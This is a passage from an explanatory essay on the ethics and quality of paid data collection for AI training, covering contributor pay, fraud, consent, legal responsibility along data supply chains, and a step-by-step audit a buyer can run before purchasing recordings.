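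Michel and colleagues didn't examine the training recordings, so it's unclear whether the companies' recruitment is to blame. They also tested voice cloning, and listeners thought ElevenLabs' copies matched the original speakers' accents about equally well in all five groups. Its software could evidently produce these accents from a sample, so the company may simply have chosen or labelled its ready-made voices badly. The tests date from 2024, and both products may have changed since.

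### Paid speech in Kenya and Nigeria

In Kenya, Wanzare and colleagues paid speakers $16 for each validated hour. In Nigeria, *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) paid a similar amount, $15, but for reading 250 sentences, which came to about an hour of audio.

The Kenyan readers earned less per hour of recording than the headline rate. They needed 800 to 1,000 sentences for one validated hour, but an hour of raw audio held only about 350. They therefore had to record for 2.3 to 2.9 hours, which works out to between $5.60 and $7 an hour.

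| | Kenya (Wanzare and colleagues) | Nigeria (Maltais and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $16 per validated hour | $15 per 250 recorded sentences |
| Consent | Given after an explanation of data use, storage and rights | Given for speech translation research |
| Recruitment | Local organisers, with quotas for age and sex | Mostly coordinators' universities, communities, friends and families |
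| Audio that failed checks | 1.5–5% of read speech, 6–17% of free speech | 3% of Yorùbá to 24% of Nigerian Pidgin training audio |
| Model results in the paper | None | Large gains for Hausa and Igbo |

The Kenyan project missed some of its recruitment targets. It wanted at least 15% of speakers to come from each of three age groups from 40 upwards, or 45% in total, but only about 9% of the speakers whose age it recorded were over 40. At least 64% of all speakers had been to college or university, although the project devoted much of the dataset to farming. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings might transcribe an elderly farmer's speech poorly, but the paper reports no error rates that would show whether it does.

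Recruiting online can leave out people who rarely go online. If they are missing from both the training data and the test data, a developer may never notice that the software fails for them. *Voice of India* (2026), a speech recognition test covering 15 languages, recruited more than 36,000 speakers through a single online community.

Maltais and colleagues tested their recordings by fine-tuning SeamlessM4T, a speech translation model, and automatically scoring how well its translations preserved meaning. For translation into English, the score rose from 14.6 to 54.9 for Hausa and from 20.6 to 52.4 for Igbo. The score for Yorùbá, which the model already handled fairly well, rose only from 57.0 to 60.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 62.1 across the four languages without fine-tuning, compared with 54.6 for the fine-tuned model. The value of paid recordings therefore depends on what the best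 available model can already do.

Bilingual raters gave even the best system's spoken translations into English an average score of 99 out of 100 for Hausa but only 73 for Igbo.

The Pidgin recordings come closest to linking the conditions of collection to a model's errors. The project lost almost a quarter of its Pidgin training audio to quality checks and couldn't afford to replace it. Fine-tuning on Pidgin alone lowered a second score, which compares the spelling of translations, from 31.1 to 18.1. The same score for Hausa rose from 15.9 to 41.9. Maltais and colleagues think the small amount of Pidgin data probably contributed. But they also had to label Pidgin as French because the model had no setting for it, so the lost recordings can't explain the whole drop.

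Separate work on Kenyan languages suggests that the number of hours of speech alone is a poor guide to quality. Gatere (2026), in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, adapted a speech recogniser to three Kenyan languages. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 34% for Dholuo, 43% for Kikuyu and 69% for Kalenjin. Gatere doesn't treat the Kalenjin figure as an independent test, because some test material had influenced the choice of model. Some transcripts also included noise labels as if they were words.

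None of this shows that better pay or clearer consent produced a better model, because people were treated too similarly in the two collections and the models were for different tasks.

### Pay per item and faked submissions

People paid per item have a reason to send more items, including repeats and other people's pictures. FHIBE provides a rare measurement of how often this might happen. Of the 15,980 images that passed the first checks on quality and consent, Sony removed 3,848 (24%) because it suspected that the sender wasn't the person in the picture.

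The true rate of fakes could be higher or lower than 24%. It could be lower because Sony threw out all of a person's pictures if it found even one online, and some people may have posted their own photographs. Of the matches its automatic search reported, 62% were wrong, so staff had to check them. The true rate could be higher because some suspicious contributors were missed. In a random sample of 400 of the remaining people, Sony found pictures of 14 (3.5%) online. At the same rate, the 2,000 contributors to the avatar collection would include 70 suspicious people.

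Xiang and colleagues suspect that some of their own ethical choices encouraged fraud. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pretend to belong to them. A minimum wage based on location may have led people to claim they lived somewhere richer. Sony also accepted old photographs to get natural, varied pictures, but these are harder to verify than photographs taken in a live session. Cleaning the data also changed the mix of people in it, because the removed pictures were more likely to show older and lighter-skinned people.

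Other collectors try to make faking less profitable. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 people in India. The project allowed no more than 15 minutes per speaker, so there was no reward for talking longer. Vendors checked speakers' addresses against identity documents and the phone's location, and software flagged duplicate files and missing consent forms. These checks are sensible, but they require the kind of documents that many Kenyan speakers were uneasy about sharing.

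Payment can also affect reviewers. In Kenya, people who checked recordings of unscripted speech earned about 2 cents per validated item, which rewards working quickly. A buyer should have someone on a fixed wage recheck a sample.

Fake submissions could damage a model, though FHIBE doesn't measure this. If one person signs up under two names, a face recognition model learns to treat pictures of the same face as different people. If that person's voice is in both the training set and the test set, a speech recogniser will seem more accurate on new speakers than it is.

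### Reluctant contributors and staged behaviour

People who don't want to take part can make recordings less useful, as the tailors in the Pearl factories did when they kept taking off their cameras. Workers may also remove the cameras mostly during awkward or tiring jobs, which would leave a robot with few examples of those jobs to learn from. To know how much unwillingness affects the model, a buyer would have to compare models trained on footage from willing and unwilling people.

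The evidence about staging is better. People in FHIBE tend to stand closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the picture than people in scraped image sets. FHIBE scored about 70 on a measure of visual variety, against 86 to 151 for three sets made without consent and 29 to 42 for two earlier sets made with consent. Many models also did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, and Xiang and colleagues think the tidier pictures are probably part of the reason. A test made from photographs of cooperative people can therefore make a model look better than it will be in use.

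Training on staged recordings could cause a related problem. A robot might learn to fold towels in a mock bedroom but fail in a real one, and an avatar might learn the manner of someone who knows she is being filmed. Wanzare and colleagues note that people hesitate and switch languages less when reading aloud than when speaking freely, which is why more than three quarters of their audio was spontaneous speech. VAANI showed people pictures and asked them to say whatever came to mind, which also allowed people who can't read to take part.

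Scripts are still useful when a company wants a voice for audiobooks, because it needs recordings of somebody reading clearly. Recordings should be made in conditions like those in which people will use the model, and a reviewer can check this by testing the model in those conditions.

### Who drops out when consent is strict

Narrow consent can change the sample if some groups refuse more often than others. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 avatar contributors are over 60, and an intermediary asks everyone to approve a second developer. If 30% of the older people and 70% of the others agree, the second developer gets data from 1,240 people, of whom 120 are over 60, so the older group's share falls from 20% to just under 10%.

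These percentages are invented, but surveys of medical research have found that willingness to take part varies with race, income and trust. Legal caution can also affect who takes part, before anybody is asked. Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington and mainland China from FHIBE, and required participants to pass a short English test. Hutiri and Hoag report that younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry were overrepresented, though they attribute the imbalance to crowdsourcing in general.

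No one seems to have measured how much strict consent alone raises a model's errors. If it does raise them, the developer can recruit more people from the groups in which many refused, explain the project better to them or give the remaining recordings from those groups more weight in training. It can't fairly use the recordings of people who said no.

### Mistreatment can still produce an accurate model

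Someone might object that this makes the ethics of collecting data depend on how well the product works. If a company tricks homeless people into giving good scans, and its phones then unlock more reliably for people with dark skin, the quality argument seems to favour the company.

The objection is right about the facts. Training software can't detect whether a person understood a consent form, and scraped pictures are often more varied than pictures from people who agreed. Careful collection can also create new problems, such as the suspected fraud in FHIBE. Anyone who defends consent only because it improves accuracy will have to abandon that defense whenever deception produces a more accurate model.

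The people who benefit from a more accurate phone aren't necessarily the people who gave the scans. A man in Atlanta who took a $5 gift card may not own a Pixel, and the improvement doesn't undo the deception. Google could have pursued the same aim openly, since many people would support making phones work equally well for everyone. Contributors are owed fair pay and the chance to consent, regardless of how that affects the error rate.

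A reviewer therefore has to check the treatment of people and the performance of the model separately, because evidence of one, such as a good consent form or a low error rate, isn't evidence of the other.

### What a reviewer should measure

| Measurement | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by group | Test people who aren't in the training set, and report errors by age, accent, skin tone and phone model | The developer gives only one average |
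| Losses by group | Count who was invited, recorded, rejected and withdrawn | A group's share falls sharply at one stage |
| Suspected fakes | Check a random sample of 400 contributors by hand | The collector has no estimate |
| Repetition | Count minutes per person and look for near-identical recordings | A few people supplied much of the data |
| Real hourly pay | Divide payments by all the time people spent, including rejected attempts | The result is far below the advertised rate |
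| Staging | Compare errors on the collected recordings with errors in ordinary use | The model does much worse in ordinary use |

Each group's results should include the number of people tested. If a test includes 20 people over 60 and the software fails for two of them, the true failure rate could be between about 1% and 32%. If it fails for 20 out of 200, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%.

The intermediary could also run part of the missing experiment by paying a random half of the 2,000 contributors a fixed sum per session and the other half by the approved minute, with the same consent form and a guaranteed minimum for everyone. The developer would train one model on each half's data and test both on the same new people. This would require an extra training run and show whether paying by the minute makes the avatar worse. The intermediary shouldn't test deception or pressure in the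 same way, because that would mean mistreating half of the contributors.

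## Assigning responsibility along the supply chain

A reviewer needs records from several companies to work out contributors' real hourly pay or count the people who refused. The recruiter knows what people heard before they signed, the intermediary has the forms and payment records, and the developer knows what the model is for.

Suppose a recruiting firm in Nairobi finds the speakers for the 2,000 recordings. A local agent runs the sessions for the intermediary, which sells the recordings to Developer A. A reseller later sells a copy to Developer B. A year after her session, a contributor sees her face in a loan advertisement made with Developer B's software. Developer B shows her lawyer a guarantee from the reseller that everybody consented. The reseller has a certificate from the intermediary, and the intermediary has a form with her name on it. But the agent, who has since changed jobs,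 ticked the box for her because the queue was long.

When an agent accepts the terms on a person's behalf, everyone else in the supply chain may have acted in good faith. Kenya's High Court found that Worldcoin's local agents had accepted the terms for users. Information also gets lost on its way down the chain. At Pearl Apparel, the HR manager didn't know what the cameras were for.

### Controllers and processors

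Under European data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Companies that make these decisions together are joint controllers. A company's role depends more on what it does than on what the contract calls it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses could be jointly responsible for notes that members took while preaching from door to door, even if the organisation never saw the notes.

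A developer that orders recordings of 500 women over 40 talking about a family quarrel is probably a joint controller of the recording sessions, even though it never meets the women. A developer that buys finished recordings usually isn't responsible for how the sessions were run, but it is still the controller of its own training and needs its own legal basis for it.

| Company | Likely role | What it should be able to prove |
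|---|---|---|
| Recruiter and local agent | Processors, unless they keep people's details for their own jobs | What the advertisement and script promised, and who pressed "agree" |
| Intermediary | Controller, or joint controller with Developer A if A designed the collection | Each person's consent and payment, and every company that received her file |
| Labelling firm | Processor | That it followed instructions and deleted its copies |
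| Reseller | Controller, unless it only delivers files for the intermediary | That contributors agreed to this sale before it happened |
| Developers A and B | Controllers of their own training | That the consent covers this model, and that they act on withdrawals |

A company that gets personal data from somebody else must normally tell the people concerned within a month who it is, what it is doing with the data and where it got it. Developer B has only codes for these people, so the intermediary would have to pass on its message. If several companies share responsibility for unlawful processing that harms someone, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves. Pointing to someone else's consent form is therefore a weak defence. But she has to find out that Developer B has her recording before she can claim anything.

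### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act should help with that, but only slightly. Since August 2025 it has required companies to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). Regulators could enforce this from 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025.

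The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what developers disclose about their training data. How much the public learns about a paid recording depends on how the developer obtained it. A developer that got a private dataset through an intermediary must describe the content in general terms, but has to name the dataset only if its use is already publicly known. A developer that licensed recordings from the rights holders has to state only that it did so and the type of data, such as video or audio. Recordings that the developer commissioned itself would probably go under "other sources", with a short description. None of these entries covers consent, payment or the country where people were recorded.

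A developer has to name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for the model. The developer would have to name the 667-hour avatar video dataset only if they used less than about 22,000 hours of public video in total.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the box for private datasets from other third parties and listed text, images, video and audio, but it named no supplier. It said only that it had worked with third parties on data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and had followed the law. Elsewhere, it described the model's audio and video simply as publicly available, so someone who read only that part would conclude that no private recordings were involved. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other", a box it had added to the Commission's "yes"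 and "no".

A Neon caller can't tell from this summary whether her calls were used to train the model. A talking-avatar model is probably too narrow to need a summary.

The AI Act's rules on data governance are stricter, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd or infers emotions. Developers of these systems will have to document how they collected the training data, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of the collection. Those records would reveal whether a recording made for an avatar had been reused for face recognition, but they will go to regulators and assessors and won't be public.

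The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The same amendment lets developers of any AI system use sensitive data to find and correct bias, if no other data would work. The developer may not pass that data to anyone else and must delete it once it has corrected the bias, so an intermediary can't use this exception to sell face templates.

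The amended act also requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes". Datasets are not on the list. Even if a dataset counts as a component, the act exempts suppliers who release their product to the public under a free and open licence, which is how the riskiest collections reach developers.

### California's disclosure law

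California's AB 2013 covers generative AI of any size, so it would apply to the avatar model if Californians can use it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information and when they were collected, but not whether the people recorded consented or were paid.

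An honest disclosure of a dataset's "sources or owners" could name the intermediary, so a contributor would know whom to ask. Developers have read the law differently. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms and omitted details of particular datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions data "that we partner with third parties to access".

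Elon Musk's company xAI wants the courts to block the law, arguing that the law forces it to speak and that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, so developers still have to comply. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law because, without it, the companies control what anyone knows about their systems.

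California's rules for data brokers may be more useful. A broker sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. This definition covers resellers, but probably not intermediaries that made the recordings themselves. Brokers must register every year and, since 2026, disclose whether they have sold Californians' data to a developer of generative AI.

### Due diligence and forced labour

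The EU's due diligence directive requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and address them. After a revision in early 2026, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* gives 26 July 2029 as the compliance deadline. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count of about 2,900 companies that meet these thresholds. The intermediary isn't one of them, but a customer like Google or Meta might be. That customer would then have a legal reason to ask how contributors were treated, though it wouldn't have to publish a list of its data suppliers.

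From 14 December 2027 the EU will also ban products made with forced labour. Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* explains that the ban doesn't cover services. Recording someone's hands is most naturally seen as a service. No one has yet tested whether a dataset counts as a product, or whether a robot trained on one counts as partly made by the people in the footage. If authorities investigated, a company would have 30 working days to show how it deals with the risk, too little time to work out who recruited whom three years earlier.

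### Tools and their limits

The most useful document is a *consent record* attached to each file. For the contributor in Nairobi, it would hold her code, the date, the exact version of the text she saw, the uses she accepted and the date the licence ends. It could also hold a hash, a short number computed from the recording, which changes if anyone edits the recording. Her name and signature would stay with the intermediary. A developer's software can then reject any file whose record doesn't allow the planned use.

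A consent record proves only that somebody pressed a button. Its link to the file also breaks easily, because cropping a video changes its hash and many programs discard attached data when they convert a file. The labelling firm and the developer therefore have to copy the contributor's code to every new version.

Nobody seems to have counted how many face, voice or movement datasets come with consent records that a buyer could check. The closest evidence concerns copyright licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70% of them and got many others wrong. Consent records are probably rarer, since one licence covers a whole dataset but consent needs a record for each person.

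*Dataset documentation* describes how the collector got consent and what it paid. It is quick to read and makes vague answers easy to spot, but it is the collector's own account.

*Audit rights* let a buyer inspect the intermediary's records and visit its sessions. They are of little use if they cover only the intermediary, because the people who know most about recruitment work for its subcontractors. Each subcontract needs to give the buyer the same rights and require the subcontractor to keep the advertisements and scripts.

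*Vetting buyers* means finding out who owns the company, what it will train and how it stores files. A fraudster can set up a respectable-looking firm, so the intermediary should deliver a small batch before handing over everything. A *resale ban* binds only the company that signed it, so a developer that buys the files from that company can say it never agreed to the ban. Contributors often can't sue over a contract between two companies unless it expressly gives them that right. The intermediary can give each buyer a slightly different selection of clips, which makes it easier to trace a leaked copy to the buyer that received it.

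A *register of transfers* lists which company received which files, when, and whether it has deleted them. If three developers each receive files from the same 2,000 contributors, the register has 6,000 entries, which fit in a spreadsheet. The register can't include copies that nobody reported. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found that researchers kept using two collections of images of people, often through altered copies, after the makers had withdrawn them.

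### Tissue banks and clothing factories

EU law requires tissue banks to keep such a register. They must be authorised and able to trace every tissue from donor to recipient and back for at least 30 years after use.

An American case from before such rules shows why. In 1985 a man who had tested negative for HIV became an organ and tissue donor after his death, and doctors discovered only in 1991 that he had been infected. *Transmission of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1 from a Seronegative Organ and Tissue Donor* (Simonds et al., 1992) reports that hospitals could account for 52 of his 58 organs and tissues, so doctors couldn't warn any recipients of the other six. Of the 41 recipients who were tested, seven had caught the virus from him.

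Complete paperwork can still be false. In the early 2000s Michael Mastromarino, a former dental surgeon in New Jersey, took bones and skin from more than 1,000 bodies in funeral homes and sold them to tissue processors with forged consent forms. A processor that checked every file would have found a form in each one, but a few calls to the families would have exposed him.

Tissue is also easier to trace than recordings because nobody can copy it, so a register of recordings will always be less complete than one of tissue. A register of recordings would still have let the contributor in the loan advertisement learn in a day that Developer B had her file.

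Clothing brands have relied on private audits of their suppliers for decades, and some of those audits have failed badly. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after the factory had received a certificate for good working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had been to the factory before, when they had less training, and when the factory paid for the audit. The last result doesn't prove that money changed what auditors wrote, because better factories may be more likely to pay for their own audits, but it is a good reason for the buyer to pay instead.

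Checks can work when buyers enforce something specific. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, ran an experiment with 84 clothing factories in Bangladesh, where the law requires committees of workers and managers to look after safety. A group of foreign brands began enforcing this rule at a random selection of them. Those factories complied better and became slightly safer, with no sign of lower wages or productivity. The brands had leverage because they could stop ordering, but an intermediary with a dozen customers will take one small buyer's complaints less seriously.

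Interviews also fail if people are afraid. A tailor whose supervisor is listening may say she volunteered even if she did not. According to the union federation industriAll Europe, the EU's guidance on forced labour warns against automatically trusting audits where workers are under threat, surveillance or pressure from managers.

### Who should be liable

Making the developer liable for recordings taken without consent puts the cost on the company that chooses how to use them and usually has the most money. It also gives developers a reason to check that consents are valid. If 5% of the 2,000 consents are invalid and each invalid one costs the developer $1,000, the total is $100,000. Even a one in ten chance of having to pay that would justify spending up to $10,000 on an audit.

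The court in *Moore* rejected a similar idea because it would expose researchers who had received cells in good faith to liability. That objection has some force when a small developer is deceived by a forged form. A defence for buyers who made a serious check would answer it, as long as a certificate like the one in Karachi doesn't count as one.

Requiring intermediaries to hold a licence would give buyers a simple check to make and let a regulator close down a bad company. But criminals won't apply, regulators already have too few staff, and the fees could end a university project recording a neglected language. Licensing makes most sense for companies that resell identifiable faces and voices.

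The legal scholar Jack Balkin (2016), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, proposes *fiduciary duties*, which would require companies that hold people's data to be loyal to those people, as a doctor is to a patient. Khan and Pozen (2019) reply in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that such a company already owes loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with its users'. The conflict is stark for an intermediary that earns money from every resale. A data trust run for contributors doesn't have this conflict, so fiduciary duties suit trusts much better.

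*Leaving responsibility to contracts* is cheap and flexible, and careful companies already do it. But it does not protect the person in the loan advertisement, who has no contract with Developer B and never saw the one between the reseller and the intermediary.

Holding developers liable unless they carried out serious checks seems the best basis for assigning responsibility, because it works even where nobody has licensed the intermediary. The parties can then agree by contract who reimburses whom.

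### An audit before buying

A buyer considering the 2,000 recordings could go through these steps in order, since the cheap ones come first.

1. *Draw the chain.* Ask for the name and task of every company from the recruiter onwards, and for the register of earlier sales. If the seller won't name them even in confidence, stop.
2. *Read what contributors read.* Get the advertisement, the recruiter's script, the payment terms and the consent text in each language, and compare them with the planned model. If the text doesn't cover that model, stop until contributors have agreed to it. A guarantee from the seller doesn't fill the gap.
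3. *Check a random sample of records.* Have the seller fix the list of contributors, then choose 60 codes and ask for their consent and payment records within two days. If 5% of the records are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. One missing form may be a filing error. Forms signed 20 seconds apart, when the text takes ten minutes to read, suggest that an agent signed them, and the buyer should stop.
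4. *Call the same 60 people.* Use an interviewer who speaks their language and doesn't work for the seller, and let the intermediary connect the calls so that the buyer never gets the numbers. Fifteen minutes each comes to 15 hours, and paying everyone $5 costs $300. Ask what they think the recording is for, what they received and what would have happened if they had said no. Stop if an employer or official put pressure on people, if the recruiter described a different product, or if anyone had to open a bank account.
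5. *Watch original clips* for children and other bystanders. A few such scenes needn't end the purchase if the seller cuts them.
6. *Test a withdrawal.* Ask a colleague to take part in one of the intermediary's sessions as an ordinary contributor and then withdraw. If nobody has acted on the request after 30 days, stop, because the buyer couldn't honour withdrawals either.
7. *Sign, then check again.* Put the audit rights, the resale ban and the duty to pass on withdrawals in the purchase contract, and repeat the calls with a new sample before using the recordings for another model.

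A buyer that stops a purchase because contributors were pressured or their consent was forged should tell the data protection authority what it found and ask the intermediary in writing to inform the contributors. If the buyer only withdraws, the seller will offer the same files to someone less careful.
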